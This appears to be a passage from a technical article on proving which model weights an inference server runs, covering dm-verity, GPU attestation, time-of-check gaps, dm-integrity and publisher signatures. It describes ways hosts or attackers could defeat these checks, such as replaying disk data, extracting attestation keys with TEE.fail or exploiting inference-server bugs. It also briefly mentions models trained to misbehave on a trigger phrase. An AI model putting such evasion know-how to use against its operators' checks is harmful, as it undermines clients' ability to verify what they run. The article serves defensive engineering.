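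The weights then move to the GPU, where dm-verity can't check them. On NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, encryption protects them on the link from the processor and on the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The GPU also produces its own attestation report, which covers its firmware and configuration, so a client can tell that the host hasn't substituted an ordinary GPU. That report contains no hash of the weights in GPU memory. If a bug in the server changed some of the weights after loading, neither report would show it.

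### Where the client's connection ends

The public key in the attestation report ties the client's connection to the attested machine, a step that zkSecurity calls vital in its audit of dstack. Checking the key helps only if the client itself makes the connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a simpler design in which the service provider decrypts each request and passes it to the protected machine. The provider could then send the request to any model or edit the answer. Someone who uses a model through another company's website is in the same position, because the verified connection, if there is one, ends at that company's server.

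A client that has checked the key can tell where an answer came from, but can't prove it to anyone else, because the saved text carries no signature. Chantasantitam and colleagues' system provides that proof by putting hashes of the prompt, tokenizer, model and response in one signed report. With the report, a single prompt to Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds instead of 15, almost entirely because the machine had to hash 15 gigabytes of weights. A session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227, because the machine hashed the weights only once. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, design similar attestations for several parties who send private data to the same model, and batch them to reduce the overhead.

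Such a report still depends on the measured program hashing the model it actually ran. Most clients can't get even the basic evidence from the largest vendors. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock didn't offer attested inference through their APIs, and that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't document any. It rated adding attested inference as feasible within two to three years if a regulator required it.

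### Flaws in the guest and the hardware

The launch measurement identifies the kernel that started, but not the state of that kernel later. The host supplies the guest's disk and network devices, and Reshetova and Bilbao warn that it could send malformed input through them to take control of a guest kernel that handles such input badly. As with BadAML, the host could then turn off dm-verity without changing the measurement.

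A user could also attack the system by sending a crafted request that exploits a bug in the inference server. This might let them change the weights in GPU memory for everyone who uses the machine afterward. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the things that a confidential virtual machine doesn't protect against, along with a guest image that was malicious from the start. dm-verity does limit how long such damage can last, because the attacker can't write to the volume and restarting the machine from the same measured software restores the original weights.

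Flaws in the hardware are worse, because they undermine the report itself. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) discusses TEE.fail, an attack in which researchers with physical access to a server used equipment costing less than a thousand dollars to extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can sign a report containing any measurement, including the one for Gemma's release, without running dm-verity.

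This matters a great deal for the client's main worry, that a provider will serve a cheaper model than it promised, because a provider that owns its servers has physical access to them and saves money by cheating. Most threat models in this field, including NVIDIA's and that of Chantasantitam and colleagues, exclude physical attacks. Imamura recommends running sensitive services on machines that belong to a neutral party, such as a large cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. The hardware maker can also revoke a vulnerable version of its firmware, but this helps only clients that check the current revocation data.

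Side channels, such as timing differences that reveal what a program is doing, mainly threaten secrets, but they can also affect the guarantee indirectly. If the host learned the private key for the client's connection through a side channel, it could impersonate the protected machine and answer with any model.

### Availability, secrecy and safety

The host can always withhold the volume, so clients still have to trust the operator for availability. Client software should treat a failed check as an error, and it should not switch to an unverified server when the verified one is unavailable. Otherwise, a host could remove the guarantee by causing an outage.

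Hashing doesn't keep the weights secret either, and a root hash doesn't show that a model is safe. Imamura, following an argument Sadeghi and Stüble made in 2004, calls a digest an identifier rather than a guarantee about meaning. If a publisher trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, dm-verity would preserve that behaviour for every client.

A root hash can tie a safety test to exact weights. Imamura proposes running the test inside a protected machine, which signs a certificate containing the weights' digest, the test's settings and the result. A company could then publish its private model's score for resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model reads) without revealing the weights. A client would compare the certificate's digest with the one in the server's report. For a Modelwrap volume, the certificate would have to include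 the dm-verity root hash, because a client without the files can't derive it from an ordinary file hash.

Imamura's prototype tests only Python code, but Chantasantitam and colleagues have done something similar for models. They attested Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and attestation lengthened the run from 7.7 to 7.9 minutes. Such a certificate proves the result of one test. The owner may have run twenty tests and published the best result, so clients should decide in advance which tests they require.

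### Other ways to protect the weights

dm-verity is one of several ways to check weights on a server. The table compares them against the same attacker, a host that controls the disk but can't reach the guest's memory.

| Method | Can the host swap the data after the check? | Full read before first use? | Extra memory | What a client can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the files or check a signature, then load from the disk | Yes | Yes | None | Which files passed the check, but not which ones the server loaded |
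| Copy into memory, then hash | No | Yes | The whole model, or one file at a time | The weights' digest, if the report includes it |
| Weights in the initrd | No | Yes | The whole model | The weights, through the launch measurement |
| Weights on the verified system disk | No | No | None | The weights, through the system's root hash |
| Encryption or checksums with a secret key | Only for older data under the same key | No | None | That someone with the key wrote the data |
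| Separate dm-verity volume | No | No | A small cache for hash blocks | The weights, through their root hash |

### Hashing first and loading later

The simplest method is a script that hashes the weight files and then starts vLLM, which reads them again. Security researchers call the gap between the two reads a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The page cache determines how much of the model is exposed, since the host can't alter cached blocks. A guest with 300 gigabytes of memory has to reread at least 254 of Kimi K2's 554 gigabytes from the disk. The host sees every request, so it can tell which reads are repeats and return different data only for those. The kernel doesn't hash the data again, so vLLM gets no error.

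A model that fits in memory is safer, but not reliably, because the kernel may still discard cached pages and some loaders skip the cache. Hashing the files again after vLLM loads them doesn't help, because the host can return the correct data for that read too.

Checking a signature leaves the same gap, because the server reads the files again after the verifier has hashed them and compared the hashes with a signed list. Tinfoil gives this as its reason for not relying on signatures alone. The gap matters much less on a computer whose disk the user controls, where a single check after downloading is usually enough.

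### Copying first and hashing afterwards

The guest can close the gap by copying the weights into its protected memory, hashing the copy and loading the model from that same copy, because the host then supplies the data only once. Chantasantitam and colleagues use this method when the data fits in memory, and need only one hash.

Copying Kimi K2 into guest memory would take 554 gigabytes, although the guest could free that memory once the weights were on the GPUs. The guest also has to read and hash a whole file before it can use any part of it. At the speed Chantasantitam and colleagues measured for Llama, one core would take about a quarter of an hour to hash Kimi K2. Hashing several files at once would shorten that.

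A modified loader could use much less memory by handling one file at a time. It would copy the file into memory, hash it, send the weights from that copy to the GPU and then free the memory. dm-verity does much the same with 4,096-byte blocks and doesn't need a modified loader.

Imamura describes an inference server that hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the digest to the attestation evidence. The advantage over dm-verity is that a client learns which weights the server loaded, whereas a dm-verity root hash shows only which weights the server could read from the volume. In both cases, the client has to trust the server's code to run the model it loaded.

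For data too large to copy, Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record as the program reads it. They combine the results into a single value that doesn't depend on the order of the reads:

combined hash = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × h(d₃ ‖ 3) × …

Here dᵢ is record i, and the multiplication is modulo a 2,048-bit prime. Including the record's number prevents the host from swapping two records unnoticed. They designed this for training data, which programs read in random order, but suggest it could also cover memory-mapped weights.

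It would suit weights poorly. Each record took about 2.4 milliseconds in the Python prototype, while SHA-256 running at a gigabyte per second hashes a 4,096-byte block in about 4 microseconds. The combined hash also reveals a change only when someone compares the final value, after the program has already used the altered data, whereas dm-verity rejects an altered block before the program can use it.

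### Weights in the boot image

An operator can also put the weights in the measured boot image. If they are in the initrd, the firmware hashes the whole file in protected memory before the kernel starts. This method also copies the weights before hashing them, so it has no gap, but the machine needs enough memory to hold all the weights before it boots. That might work for a model of a few hundred megabytes.

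A larger model has to go on the operating system's disk. If dm-verity protects that disk, the integrity guarantee is as strong as with a separate volume, but this method requires the repeated rebuilding that led Tinfoil to reject it.

### Encryption with integrity tags

dm-verity can't protect a disk that the guest has to write to. dm-integrity, another device-mapper target, can. According to the Linux kernel's *dm-integrity* page, it stores a small tag for each sector, updates the tag when the data changes and compares the two on every read.

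If the guest computes the tag with a simple checksum or an ordinary hash, a hostile host can alter a sector and compute a matching tag. An HMAC prevents this because computing it also requires a secret key. dm-integrity can also work with dm-crypt to provide authenticated encryption, which hides the data and returns an error if someone has altered it, whereas ordinary disk encryption would return random bytes.

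Neither form stops the host from returning an old sector with its old tag, since both were once valid. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) concludes that only separate trusted storage could reveal such a replay. dm-verity rejects an old block because it doesn't match the current root hash.

Replay is a serious problem for a database but a small one for model weights, because the owner writes the volume once and can use a new key for each version. If the host receives only the finished volume, it has no older sectors with valid tags under that key.

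The larger drawback for clients is that a valid tag doesn't identify the model. It shows only that someone with the secret key wrote the sector, and a provider with the key can write any model. An outsider can't rebuild the volume and compare a public value, as they can with a root hash. Authenticated encryption therefore suits an owner who deploys a private model on somebody else's server and trusts their own key. Modelwrap's encrypted format puts a hash tree inside ordinary encryption, so the owner keeps the model secret and clients still get a root hash.

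dm-integrity remains useful for data that changes while the server runs, such as saved conversations. To survive crashes, it normally writes everything twice, first to a journal and then to its final place, which halves the writing speed. Its header is also on the untrusted disk. The kernel by default refuses to recalculate the tags of an HMAC-protected volume, because an attacker could otherwise edit the header to start a recalculation and get valid tags for altered data.

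### What a signature adds

A root hash identifies a set of files but not the person who published them. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who upload models under names resembling those of well-known organizations. Researchers have also found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let a stranger upload files to someone else's account. If a provider packed such a model, an outsider who rebuilt the volume from the same repository would get a matching root hash even though both had the wrong model.

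A publisher's signature addresses this. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes a tool that lists the path and hash of every file in a model and signs the list. This prevents anyone from combining files from two signed versions, which signing each file separately would allow. With the default method, the signature also goes into Sigstore's public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

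The log makes misuse visible but doesn't certify that a model is good. It also helps only if publishers take part. Hugging Face has long supported signed commits, a different kind of signature, and Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found these signatures on fewer than 2% of models.

Signatures and root hashes work best together. Someone who rebuilds a volume can first verify the publisher's signature on their own computer, then pack the files and compare the resulting root hash with the attested one. The signature shows that the publisher signed the files, the rebuild shows that those files produce the root hash, and the attestation report links that hash to the machine.

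A publisher could save clients the rebuild by computing the root hash with Modelwrap and adding it to the signed list, which has room for extra information. Clients would then only have to compare two short values. The publisher would need to state which pack schema it used. It would also need to keep the signature outside the packed repository, because adding a file there would create a new commit and therefore a new root hash.
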